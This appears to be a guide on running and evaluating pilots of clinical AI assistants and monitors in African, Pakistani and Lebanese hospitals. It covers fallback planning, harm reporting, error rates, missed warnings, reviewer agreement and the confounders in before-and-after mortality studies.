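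A fallback is simplest when the old way of working is still in use. Penda's clinicians could continue with the EMR if AI Consult failed, and its green tick showed that the check had run. Without such a signal, a failed connection looks the same as a check that found no problems. A hospital that replaces its paper forms should keep a stock of them in each room and practise working a shift without the tool.

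### Reporting harm and stopping

In the Kenyan trial, research assistants who did not work for Penda called patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The team reported every hospital admission or death to the sponsor, the ethics committees and an independent data and safety monitoring board within 48 hours of learning of it, and sent a detailed report within five working days. A study physician reviewed each case first, and a panel of family physicians made the final decision on its cause.

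The safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The trial had 33 serious events among 9,691 patients. At that rate, the first review would have covered only three or four, far too few to compare patients treated with and without the tool. An early review is useful mainly for examining each case closely.

Telephoning patients probably finds much more harm than waiting for staff to report it. During the earlier rollout, Penda relied on safety reports, which any staff member could file. It received 12, including two deaths, from nearly 40,000 visits. The trial recorded six deaths among a quarter as many patients. The two counts are not fully comparable, because staff file a report only when they suspect a problem with the care. Still, a small hospital should telephone patients who have gone home. For inpatients,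 it can check the ward's registers of deaths and transfers every week.

For each report, Penda's reviewers asked whether care had fallen short, how serious the event was, and whether AI Consult had contributed to it or could have prevented it. They found no case where its advice had caused harm. In three cases, the tool was in use but failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a medicine she should not have had.

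A single hospital can use the same questions on a one-page form and ask a clinician from another hospital to read the answers. It should agree beforehand on which events will require switching the tool off immediately, such as a serious injury linked to its advice or one patient's data appearing in another's record. Someone on every shift needs the authority to switch it off and should practice doing so before the first day.

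### What parallel running protects and hides

The Pakistan maternity pilot kept the paper card in use throughout, so the next doctor could rely on it if the app failed or got a number wrong. This was a sound choice for a first trial of new software in pregnancy care. The project paid the 26 participating staff for their extra time.

Double entry also makes the results harder to interpret. Staff had to complete both the card and the electronic record, so the pilot could not show how long a visit would take with the app alone. Mustafa and colleagues did not measure the time spent on double entry. A doctor's complaint that the app is slow may be about having to write everything twice.

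The pilot also covered little of the department's work. It produced 502 records for new patients and 42 for returning ones, while the department saw roughly 21,000 patients over the same seven months. That is about one record for every 40 patients, and about 20 for each participating staff member. Staff may have used the app mainly on quiet days or with patients who had time. It is also hard to tell whether they would have used it without payment.

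The small number of returning patients recorded matters even more, because the record was meant to follow each woman through several antenatal visits. Either few women came back during the pilot or, more likely, staff recorded later visits only on the card. So the pilot hardly tested whether a doctor could safely rely on an earlier electronic record, or what happened when that record was wrong.

The app also changed what staff wrote on the card. One nurse navigator said that after she stopped using the app, she still asked about social and economic history and wrote the answers on the card. She had also begun to note which relative had diabetes instead of just "yes" or "no". Another nurse navigator also kept asking the additional questions. This is a benefit, but it makes cards filled in during the pilot a poor baseline for judging the app. The team should photograph a sample of cards before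 anyone uses the app.

Parallel running should therefore have an end date. After a few weeks, once the error rate is acceptable, a small group of staff could record each visit only in the app and print a copy for the patient to take home. She would still have a paper record if she went to another hospital, and the team could measure how long a visit takes without double entry.

### Training and support after launch

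Penda divided its rollout into two periods. In the first, from 30 January to the end of February 2025, clinicians received training at the start but no further encouragement. Managers observed clinicians in every clinic and collected their complaints through surveys and online meetings. In the first two weeks, about 13% of clinicians' ratings of the tool's responses were negative. This share later fell to between 4% and 7%.

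From March, besides coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with colleagues, Penda held teaching sessions on real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. It also recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well. The share of visits left in red started at 35–40% in both groups, then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

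Penda and OpenAI credit this active support for much of the tool's effect. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool in the second period, but only 4% fewer in the first, a difference that could have been chance. However, engineers also made the tool faster and its alerts more reliable during the first period, and clinicians had more practice by the second. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was no larger in the second period than in the first. OpenAI also paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Coaching probably helped, but these results don't show how much of the improvement a hospital would lose without it. The later trial added no incentives to promote use, so it tested something closer to the tool on its own.

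Coaching did not help everyone. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates of visits left in red cut their rate from 20% to zero. Those with the highest rates got worse towards the end and may have stopped paying attention.

In Pakistan, doctors' engagement with the app depended on their seniority. Trainee doctors had fewer duties elsewhere, so they had time to complete the records and answer the app's questions. Senior doctors, who also supervised the labour ward and assisted in operations, often left the medical questions unanswered. They found the red flags less useful because they already knew most of what the flags showed.

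The evidence for this difference is limited. Mustafa and colleagues interviewed four of the most active users and the consultant who oversaw the pilot. Two of the four users were quoted as junior doctors but were nurse navigators, and the other two were a senior trainee and a house officer. They interviewed nobody who had tried the app and stopped using it. The workload explanation is still plausible, and would be a reason to give the long questions to trainees and show consultants only the serious warnings.

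### Bringing a monitor into a Malawian critical care unit

The IMPALA project in Malawi shows how weekly staff changes affect training on a ward. Its monitor continuously displays a child's heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. Mwale and colleagues studied its use in the eight-bed high-dependency unit at Zomba Central Hospital from November 2022 to October 2023. They describe no live predictions. Staff saw current readings and alarms while the project collected data for algorithms, which were still in development when the study appeared in August 2025. The results therefore cover the introduction of a device with alarms, but not whether staff would trust an AI forecast.

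Before the launch, the project spent five days training the hospital's staff, with separate sessions for nurses, doctors and clinical officers, technicians, and support staff such as cleaners. It also trained five study nurses to help connect children to the monitors, in a unit that normally has one nurse per shift. But nurses who joined later often had only a brief introduction and were not confident about connecting a child or changing the settings. Of the 24 health workers surveyed, 23 had no training in paediatric critical care. Where staff rotate weekly, a hospital needs a short practical session at the start of each rotation, led by a permanent staff member.

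False alarms were the other main barrier. Sensors came off when children moved, and some monitors froze or gave blood pressure readings that were too high. Nurses had trouble telling false alarms from real ones, so they began to ignore alarms, set the limits very high or low, or turn the alarms off. Penda tried to avoid this kind of alert fatigue with its thresholds. A pilot team should check the settings every week, because a monitor may be silent only because someone has turned off its alarm.

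Staff liked having all the readings in one place, the clear colours and a battery that lasted up to four hours during power cuts. They estimated that they spent 1.8 hours a day monitoring children with the new system, compared with 3.3 hours before it. These figures do not come from timed observations, and the study's abstract gives them the wrong way round.

Nearly all of the 72 family caregivers surveyed said that staff had asked them to watch their child at night and report changes, and many reattached loose oxygen sensors. However, four of the nine caregivers interviewed had feared that the monitor could harm or even kill a child. They had seen that the children who died were often connected to it, as would be expected when staff connect the sickest children. Some lost this fear as they saw the monitor in use. The survey excluded caregivers whose children had died in the unit, who may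 have been the most likely to blame the device. Before attaching a device, staff should explain what it does and why the sickest patients have it.

### Wrong settings, hidden alerts and shift changes

During the Kenyan trial, a wrong setting in the EMR gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before the team corrected it. The damage was small, but the same kind of mistake could switch the tool off for clinicians who have come to rely on its warnings. Someone should compare the list of active accounts with the staff roster every morning.

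A fault in displaying alerts can endanger patients. Early in Penda's rollout of AI Consult, an infant with vomiting, fever and a low oxygen level died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not yet appear reliably, and the system did not record whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Before the first patient, the team should test on every device that red alerts appear and that the system records when a clinician acknowledges them.

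The other death in Penda's safety reports was of a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, whose clinician was in the comparison group. AI Consult was running in the background and had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Reviewers thought that acting on them might have prevented the lapse in care. If a live pilot hides the tool's warnings from a comparison group, someone therefore needs to read the serious ones the same day, as in a silent test.

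Shift changes disrupted both Kenyan studies. In the earlier one, the researchers had to exclude 1,166 visits because clinicians from both groups had seen the same patient, mostly because of a handover. In the trial, 306 visits involved more than one clinical officer, and another 570 involved clinical officers who had not consented to take part. Agweyu and colleagues attribute these deviations to shift changes, patients' preferences, follow-up reviews and clinic routines.

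Almost every patient on a ward passes from one shift to the next. If only some of the staff have the assistant, the nurse who takes over may not see a warning that the afternoon nurse saw. It is simpler to introduce the tool to everyone on the ward, including temporary staff, and to add unresolved warnings to the handover sheet.

### A commercial pilot at Al-Hamshari Hospital

Companies also run pilots, and the public may learn little about the results. Rhazes AI, a company based in the UK and Qatar, introduced its assistant in the outpatient and emergency departments of Al-Hamshari Hospital in southern Lebanon. The Palestine Red Crescent Society runs the hospital, which has 80 beds and 56 doctors and treats over 4,000 patients a month, mostly Palestinian refugees. According to Tech.eu's *Rhazes AI launches first clinical assistant pilot in a conflict zone* (2025), the company funded the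 pilot and planned it as a non-randomized controlled trial from August to November 2025. The assistant transcribes consultations, writes notes and suggests diagnoses and treatment.

The hospital had one computer per floor, so the doctors used smartphones. Arab News' *How technology is saving lives in Lebanon's refugee hospital* (2025) reports that the company also supplied small printers. Such printers could have ended the double entry in Pakistan, because the patient's paper copy could be printed from the dictated record.

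The company told Arab News that the system can work offline and send data once the connection returns. But *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management* describes a system that uses LLMs and other services from Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Unless the company has since added a model that runs on the phone, offline use probably means that doctors can save notes for later but get no advice while the patient is in the room. The company's chief executive also argues that password-protected records are safer than paper, which is easily lost. Phones are easily lost too, and Computer Weekly's *AI supports care of Palestinian refugees in Lebanon hospital* reports that doctors used their own. The hospital would need to know what data remains on a doctor's phone when the doctor leaves.

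The accounts of the study also differ. Tech.eu listed the planned measures as documentation time, doctors' confidence in their decisions and patient flow, while Arab News listed diagnostic accuracy instead of confidence. Computer Weekly listed the number of patients seen, deaths relative to admissions, record quality, and staff and patient satisfaction. Computer Weekly also reported that half the doctors would use the tool and half would not, while Arab News reported that most staff used it daily. Both can be true only if Arab News did not count the comparison group or if some of that group had started using the tool.

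The company's chief executive said good data were hard to collect in a hospital that had kept everything on paper. By early December 2026, a year after the pilot was due to end, no evaluation appears to have been published. So far, the pilot shows that a company can get an assistant running on phones in a very poorly equipped hospital, but not whether it saved doctors time or made care safer. A hospital that accepts a company's offer should first agree in writing on the main measure, who holds the data, and a date by which the results will be public even if they are disappointing.

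## Counting errors in live use

Any of the recordings, transcripts, records, warnings and notes from a live pilot can contain mistakes. A claim such as "96% accurate" means little unless the reader knows which of these it describes and what the errors were divided by. The table lists the rates a hospital should report and who could judge each one.

| Error rate | What to count | Out of | Who can judge |
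|---|---|---|---|
| Word errors | Words wrong, missing or added in the transcript | Words spoken | Anyone fluent in the language, from the recording |
| Reversed meanings | Dictations in which a "no" became a "yes", or the reverse | All dictations | A nurse or junior doctor, from the recording |
| Wrong fields | Fields that differ from what the doctor said, before and after the doctor's corrections | All fields | A nurse or junior doctor, from the recording |
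| False warnings | Warnings that are wrong or do not fit the patient | All warnings | Two senior clinicians |
| Missed dangers | Patients in danger without a warning about it | All patients in danger | Two senior clinicians, who also review patients without warnings |
| Harmful advice followed | Harmful advice that staff acted on | All harmful advice | Two senior clinicians from outside the project |
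| Good advice ignored | Good advice that staff did not act on | All good advice | The same two clinicians |

### Choosing records and reviewers

Mustafa and colleagues analysed 297 of the more than 500 records from the Pakistan maternity pilot. They rightly left out the first phase, when they were still collecting recordings to tune the speech software and rewriting the LLM's instructions. Their removal of 19 incomplete records is harder to defend, because a record may be incomplete when the connection failed or the doctor gave up, and both should count as failures. Including these records would add 19 failures to a total of 316 records, or 6%.

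The review of AI Consult version 1, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, used a sampling method that a hospital could copy. The researchers took all visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the full consultation, and drew 1,500 at random, in proportion to the number of patients in each of five age groups. A sample of that size is large enough to estimate an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point. To allow for similarities between visits, such as those handled by the same clinician, the researchers treated the 1,500 visits as equivalent to 750 unrelated ones in this calculation. They then removed 30 records used to train reviewers and one routine follow-up visit, leaving 1,469. When a clinician had used the tool more than once in a visit, the reviewers judged only the first response.

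Thirty Kenyan doctors, chosen from 162 applicants, reviewed the records. They attended a half-day workshop and then scored 30 training records, for which four of the study's authors had already agreed on the correct scores. Anyone who was two or more points off on any answer would have been excluded, but all 30 passed. For a random tenth of the records, a second doctor scored the case without seeing the first doctor's scores.

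The choice of reviewers can matter more than the size of the sample. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes an earlier audit of version 1, in which Penda's own quality team scored 99 responses and found none harmful. The 30 doctors later judged 7.8% of responses harmful. If that was the true rate, the chance of finding none in 99 was about one in 3,000, so the two groups probably applied different standards. The doctors rated only 2.5% of responses as a major concern. At that rate, an audit of 99 would find none about 8% of the time, so the audit may have been too small to find the worst advice.

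A single hospital cannot recruit 30 reviewers, but it can ask two doctors, at least one from another hospital, to score the same 30 records separately. They can then compare their scores and write down what counts as harmful before they score the rest.

### Word errors and repeated phrases

Three members of the Pakistani team transcribed the recordings of all 297 patients by hand and compared their transcripts with the automatic ones. The word error rate was 32%, about twice the 16.4% measured when the team tuned the software. Much of the excess came from Whisper repeating phrases. When one doctor said "surgical history is not significant", the transcript repeated it over and over.

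Suppose a doctor dictates 100 words and the software makes 16 errors, a rate of 16%. If the software also repeats a five-word phrase three extra times, it adds 15 words that nobody spoke, and the rate rises to 31%. For the phrase alone, the rate would be 15 added words divided by five spoken ones, or 300%.

The rate fell to 16.2% after the team removed the repeated text. The repetitions caused no errors in the records, so this lower rate better reflects how reliable the records are. But doctors checked every transcript on the screen and had to read the repeated text, which the higher rate includes, so a hospital should report both. *Beyond WER* (2026), a study of how noise affects AI note-taking software, does this by reporting added words per word spoken as a separate rate.

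The same study also counts the share of conversations in which at least one clinically relevant item changes between present and absent, such as "no fever" becoming "fever". This figure is probably more useful for a ward. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, asked clinicians to compare automatic transcripts with what doctors and patients had said and to label the clinical impact of each difference as none, minimal or significant. Word error rate and the other standard measures correlated poorly with these labels. If a hospital has only a few hours, it should listen to 100 dictations and check only the numbers, the names of medicines and words such as "no" and "not".

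### Errors a doctor cannot see

To test the records, the Pakistani team filled in the template by hand from the corrected transcripts and compared these records with the LLM's field by field. The LLM filled in 96.2% of fields correctly, which again means about three wrong fields per record.

A senior gynaecologist then sorted the errors by what a doctor could do about them:

- Errors that needed no action, such as a misspelled birthplace, affected under 1% of all fields.
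- Errors that a doctor could spot and correct from the rest of the record, such as "Duplascon" for the medicine Duphaston, also affected under 1%.
- Errors that a doctor could not detect without the original recording affected up to 2.5%. In one record, the number of abortions was 2 instead of 1.

Mustafa and colleagues emphasise that 97.5% of fields were either correct or had errors that doctors could ignore or fix. But only 3.8% of fields were wrong, so about half to two-thirds of the errors were undetectable, or one and a half to two per record. Even a careful doctor cannot remove these errors by checking the record before saving it, because the record looks plausible.

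The true number of uncorrected errors is probably higher, because the gynaecologist worked from a spreadsheet that showed the correct record alongside and marked every error in red. A doctor in a crowded clinic has neither. The team did not report how many wrong fields doctors corrected before saving, although any errors they missed stay in the record that the next doctor reads. A hospital can count these corrections by keeping both the LLM's version and the saved version of each record.

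The comparison also treats the doctor's words as true. If the doctor misreads a laboratory slip aloud, the wrong number counts as correct. An automatic "No" also counts as correct when nobody asked the woman about that field.

### Why accurate warnings say nothing about missed ones

Two senior gynaecologists independently rated all 335 red flags that the assistant raised for the 297 patients. On average, they rated 96.3% as medically accurate and 93.9% as relevant to the patient. These figures are for flags that the team had already revised after doctors complained that they were too general.

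The ratings measure how often the assistant's warnings were right (positive predictive value), not how many of the women in danger got a warning (sensitivity). Of the 297 women, 163 had at least one flag and 134 had none. If the assistant had missed severe anaemia in 20 of those 134, the 335 flags would still be 96.3% accurate. It could also miss dangers among the women with flags, for example by warning about a woman's weight but not her blood pressure. Mustafa and colleagues recommend an evaluation method that includes looking for missing flags, but they report no results from doing so.

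Part of this check would have taken little work, because the team had 297 records filled in by hand. Ordinary code could have listed every woman whose haemoglobin or blood pressure crossed a limit and compared the list with the assistant's flags. This would miss dangers the thresholds don't cover, such as a baby that has stopped moving, and abnormal values that nobody measured. To find those, a clinician has to review patients for whom the assistant raised no warning.

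The invented example below shows how such a sample could look in a department with 3,000 patients a month, where the assistant gives a serious warning for 300 of them.

| | Patients | Reviewed | In danger among those reviewed | Estimate for the whole month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 300 | 150 | 120 | 240 |
| Without a warning | 2,700 | 300 | 6 | 54 |

The estimated sensitivity is 240 / (240 + 54), or 82%. A team that counted only the reviewed patients would get 120 / (120 + 6), or 95%, because it reviewed half of the patients with warnings but only a ninth of the others. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* calls this verification bias and describes it as common when researchers choose records by the software's own result. Scaling each group up to its real size, as in the last column, corrects this bias.

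Six missed patients are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 300 runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%, which puts the sensitivity between 67% and 92%. Reviewing 1,200 patients without warnings would narrow the range to about 75% to 87%, but would take 100 hours at five minutes a record. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that statistical correction works badly when the sample contains few missed cases. In one of its examples, researchers had verified only 97 of 6,745 people with negative tests.

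Measuring very rare dangers takes far larger samples. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot and found 80 in which a safety filter had missed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, 0.4%, a sample of 300 would probably have contained about one. An LLM read every conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed only those that it had flagged and the filter had not. A hospital could screen its notes this way, but clinicians would still need to read some of the notes that the LLM had passed.

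*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM that looked for unsafe prescriptions in English patient records. The sample had 300 patients: 100 whom a set of prescribing rules had marked as risky, 100 similar patients without such a mark, and another 100 unmarked patients, half of whom the LLM had raised a concern about. A clinician reviewed the 277 patients with usable data. The LLM recognised every patient who had a problem (sensitivity 100%, with a confidence interval from 98.2%), but it got all the problems and the proposed solution right in only 46.9% of patients. A hospital that records only whether a warning appeared could therefore overestimate how often the LLM's reviews are fully correct.

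Reviewers also need a reliable way to decide which patients were in danger. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI for tuberculosis screening, describes a study of people living with tuberculosis patients in which a single sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases. Closer follow-up found the disease in more than 30% of those with a high AI score and a negative first test. Judged by the first test alone, those correct warnings would have counted as false. The equivalent in a hospital is to wait until the patient's outcome is known before deciding whether a warning was wrong.

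The Kenyan clinics provide the most direct evidence on missed dangers. In the earlier study of AI Consult version 2, independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits without seeing the tool's colours. They found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final colour for treatment was green and 68.1% where it was red. For diagnosis, the rates were 20.5% and 46.2%. For the choice of tests, the rate was about 30% under every colour. Many of these errors were probably not dangerous, but staff should not treat a green tick as approval.

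### Harmful and helpful advice in 1,469 visits

In the review of AI Consult version 1, 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%) contained invented or inaccurate content. Fourteen involved a misread medicine or abbreviation. Eight contradicted the notes, for instance by stating that a patient showed no signs of dehydration when nobody had recorded whether there were any. Another eight misjudged a measurement. For the remaining 20, the reviewers had not explained the error clearly enough to classify it, so a review form should require a sentence on what was wrong.

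They found harmful advice more than twice as often, in 115 responses (7.8%). At least 65 of these contained nothing invented, so checking only for invented content would miss more than half of the harmful advice. The most common problems were an unsuitable medicine (54 responses) and failure to mention an important possible diagnosis (37). Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Follow-up found no patients harmed by it.

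In 118 visits, the tool reduced a risk that was already in the clinician's notes. The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully removed, but according to its results section, clinicians removed 67 fully and 51 partly. Per 1,000 visits, the tool reduced a risk in about 80, and its harmful advice reached the notes in about 46.

The paper compares the 58% with 22% for helpful advice, meaning that clinicians reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits where one existed. The 22% depends on how many visits began with a risk, for which the paper gives two counts. When asked about the clinician's first notes, reviewers identified a safety concern in 547 visits. When later asked whether the tool had reduced the initial risk, they answered "no risk" for 803 visits, which leaves 666 that began with a risk.

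The larger number, 666, appears to include risks that arose later. It combines 118 visits with a reduced risk and 548 without. The 548 equals the sum of three other figures in the paper: 420 visits in which the clinician kept to a risky plan, 115 with harmful advice from the tool, and 13 in which the clinician introduced a new risk unprompted. Without the last two groups, 538 visits remain, close to the 547 from the first question. The share of visits with a reduced risk is about 22% with either of those totals and 18% with 666, so the imbalance is large in every case.

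Clinicians do not necessarily prefer bad advice. Helpful advice requires the clinician to change something, often after explaining the plan to the patient, while harmful advice may require no change. When the researchers looked again at the 37 most serious cases, many were matters of judgement, and most involved an omission, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or medicine that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then did nothing would end up with the harmful advice in the notes. One reviewer also accounted for ten of the 37 cases.

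The review counted only visits in which a clinician had asked for help, and it had no comparison group. A "risk in the first notes" may also be something the clinician already planned to address but had not yet typed. The figure of 118 therefore probably overstates the benefit. An assistant can also do harm by agreeing with an existing mistake, even if it adds no new one, so a hospital should count these agreements separately.

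### A thousand red alerts and the human check

In the trial of version 2, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of six family physicians review 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. The panel rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly unsafe, so 4.2% were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If about 350 of Penda's 1,000 daily visits produced one red alert each, as the earlier study suggests, about 15 alerts a day would come with unsafe or inappropriate advice, and about four of those would be clearly unsafe.

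This 4.2% cannot be compared directly with the 7.8% for version 1, because the reviewers, the scale and the kind of output all differed. The 4.2% also covers only red alerts, so it does not count dangers that the tool left green.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%). The panel considered 716 of these 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified. At most 274 of the unjustified decisions involved a refusal (232) or unsafe advice (42). In the other 442 or more, clinicians had followed acceptable advice in full or in part. Most had presumably left out something that the panel thought essential.

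Developers usually present the clinician as the safeguard against a wrong answer. The clinician must then both reject bad advice and act on good advice, and the Kenyan figures are poor for both. Experiments also give reason to doubt that clinicians will reject bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a usable tool would be, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But a clinical officer working alone at night is likely to be closer to the inexperienced readers than to the very experienced ones.

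Showing sources does not solve this problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered written questions, first alone and then after seeing an LLM's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

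In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of the citations supported the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician whom the LLM had already persuaded may have judged its citations more favourably. But they weaken the argument that users can protect themselves by checking an answer against its source, which was Ren's reason for keeping the guidelines in the offline assistant for midwives in Zanzibar.

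Before relying on staff to catch the assistant's errors, a hospital can test how well they do it. It could give them 20 written cases with the assistant's advice, including five in which a senior doctor has inserted an error, and count how many errors they catch. The test should never involve live patients. If staff catch only two of the five, the hospital needs another safeguard for the most dangerous kinds of advice, such as having a pharmacist check doses.

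### What notes leave out

All the Kenyan reviews judged care from written notes, and this affects the figure of 71.6% most. A clinician may ignore advice to order a test because the patient cannot pay or the laboratory has no reagents. If the notes do not mention the reason, a reviewer sees an unexplained refusal. Some clinicians also had good reasons to disagree with version 2. One complained in the survey that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

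Reviewers can also miss errors when notes are incomplete. Of the 12 patient safety reports from Penda's earlier rollout, three concerned visits where the history or notes were too limited for the tool to have helped. Reviewers reading the same notes would have had the same problem.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the earlier Kenyan study, two physicians rated each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29 (where 0 is chance), even though they had received training, worked examples and regular advice sessions. With agreement this low, one reviewer's verdict on a single visit is weak evidence, and a clinician should not be disciplined because of it. Comparisons between two groups are more reliable, provided the reviewers do not know which group each note came from.

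Two additions would make a review of notes more informative. First, clinicians who dismiss a red alert could be asked to tap a reason, such as "not available here", "patient declined", "already done" or "I disagree". This takes a few seconds and tells reviewers why the alert was dismissed, and frequent reasons help identify what needs fixing. Second, a senior doctor could see a small random sample of patients, perhaps two a day, soon after the visit and without reading the notes or the assistant's advice. In a month, this gives the hospital about 60 cases in which to compare the record and the warnings with the senior doctor's findings.

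## Before-and-after studies in hospitals

Counting an assistant's errors does not establish whether it reduces deaths. A randomized trial is the fairest test, but a single hospital often cannot run one. The same few nurses look after every patient on a ward, and they can keep habits learned from the tool after they stop using it, as the nurse navigators in Pakistan did, so patients assigned to care without it would benefit too. Randomizing whole hospitals avoids this problem but requires many hospitals. A single hospital therefore usually compares its results before and after introducing the tool.

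### How the past can mislead

The difference between before and after includes the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Hospitals usually get equipment, training and visits from senior doctors along with an assistant, and any of these could help on its own. Delaryd (2026), in *Fler barn överlever med bättre förlossningsvård i Afrika*, reports that better care during labour in four African countries cut stillbirths and newborn deaths by 22%. A hospital that retrains its midwives to use a new monitor may get some of that benefit even if the monitor has no effect.

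Death rates also change, gradually or suddenly, for no obvious reason. In one Namibian hospital, newborn deaths rose from 11.4 to 14.1 per 1,000 live births in the first year of a programme to review deaths and improve care, then fell to 7.7 by the end of the study (*Mortality impact of implementing maternal perinatal deaths surveillance and response*). A team that stopped after a year would have reported harm. Wrongly reporting a benefit is probably more common, because managers tend to look for a new tool after an unusually bad period, and death rates usually move back towards normal afterwards.

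Both mistakes are easier to make when numbers are small. The Ethiopian study *The effect of continuous electronic fetal monitoring on mode of delivery* compared two ways of monitoring 588 low-risk women in labour. No baby died in either group, so the study could not show whether the choice of method affected survival.

The mix of patients may change too. During a nurses' strike in Zimbabwe in 2020, admissions to the newborn unit at Sally Mugabe Central Hospital fell to 28 babies a week, from 78 in mid-2019. The share who died rose to 34%, compared with 21% over the whole period from June 2019 to December 2021, but the number of deaths hardly changed. Presumably the sickest babies still came, while less sick babies stayed away. A tool introduced just after the strike would have seemed to reduce the death rate even if it had no effect.

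Finally, the way deaths are counted may change. Staff sometimes record deaths during labour as newborn deaths, according to *Implementation of a novel continuous fetal Doppler (Moyo)*. *Counting missing babies in Tanzania* notes that a database of newborn units can miss babies who die quickly on the labour ward. If a new electronic record picks up deaths that the paper register missed, the death rate will appear to rise when the tool starts.

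### Fetal monitoring at Area 25 hospital in Lilongwe

A baby who is short of oxygen during labour often has an abnormal heart rate. Midwives can detect this by listening at intervals, but doing it properly takes one midwife per woman in the last stage of labour, and few Malawian wards have enough staff. The software at Area 25, PeriWatch Vigilance, reads the continuous trace from a heart monitor, gives a provisional interpretation and alerts staff when the pattern is abnormal. It went live on 10 March 2021, according to *With new technology, Texas Children’s is helping mothers in Malawi avoid risks* (Texas Children's, 2021).

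Chiweza and colleagues compared the six months before with the six months after. The table adds rates per 1,000 deliveries and the change in each rate.

| | Before | After | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 3,843 | 4,083 | |
| Stillbirths during labour | 15 (3.9 per 1,000) | 1 (0.2) | −94% |
| Early newborn deaths | 29 (7.5) | 7 (1.7) | −77% |
| Both kinds of death | 44 (11.4) | 8 (2.0) | −83% |
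| Caesareans | 403 (105) | 514 (126) | +20% |

The death rate fell from 11.4 to 2.0, a drop of 83%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 92%, so chance is not a credible explanation. At the old rate, the hospital would have had 47 deaths in the second period instead of 8.

The cause of the fall is much harder to establish. The software was available in only four of the nine labour rooms and two antenatal rooms. If it prevented every death in those rooms and changed nothing in the other five labour rooms, all eight remaining deaths would have occurred in those five. The monitored rooms would then have had to include the women who would otherwise have lost 39 of the 47 babies. That is possible if staff were very good at sending high-risk women to the monitored rooms, but it is at least as likely that care improved in every room. Chiweza and colleagues did not publish deaths by room,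 which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The caesareans raise a similar doubt. Staff performed about 86 more than the old rate would have produced, and there were 39 fewer deaths. If the extra operations explain the fall in deaths, nearly one in two saved a life, which would be a remarkably high proportion for fetal monitoring. Some babies may instead have survived because staff acted sooner in operations they would have done anyway.

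Several other things changed or were already in place:

- Staff received training in using the monitors and in recognising abnormal heart rates, which would help them in rooms without the software too.
- A new protocol told staff when to pass an alert to a consultant-level doctor.
- Obstetricians were available 24 hours a day to interpret the traces.
- In 95% of caesareans, the baby was delivered within 30 minutes of the decision to operate, and fewer than 5% of the wounds became infected.
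- The study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have affected staffing and which women came.
- If the researchers counted from the launch date, most of Malawi's rainy season fell in the first period, when malaria is more common and roads are worse.

The obstetricians and fast caesareans cannot explain the fall if they were the same in both periods, but Chiweza and colleagues do not report in their published letter whether they were. The result might not hold in hospitals without them, because an alert at night helps only if someone can operate. Chiweza and colleagues acknowledge that round-the-clock obstetricians are uncommon in similar settings, though doctors elsewhere could read the traces remotely. They also warn that staff expectations and the selection of patients may have biased the results, and recommend a prospective trial, but only in a hospital where surgery is already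 safe.

Texas Children's Hospital and the United Nations Population Fund paid for the study. PeriGen, which makes the software, provided technical support but no money.

Press figures differ from the paper and from one another. Baylor College of Medicine announced a fall of about 75%, which is close to the fall in newborn deaths alone. PeriGen gives 82%, which is the fall in the raw count from 44 to 8 and does not adjust for the larger number of deliveries in the second period. MedAngel's *Donated, Life-Saving AI Transforms Maternal Care in Malawi* gives the same 82% as the result of three years' use, which suggests that somebody relabelled the six-month result. No later study from the hospital appears to have been published by early December 2026, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the improvement lasted.

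Controlled studies elsewhere have had mixed results. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, randomly assigned women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland to continuous monitoring with or without software that helped staff read the trace. The software made no difference to the rate of poor outcomes, which was about 0.7% of babies in each group. The trial tested a different product, and British and Irish midwives have more training in reading traces than most staff in Lilongwe. Still, it is a reason to suspect that the monitors, training and protocol at Area 25 did more than the AI.

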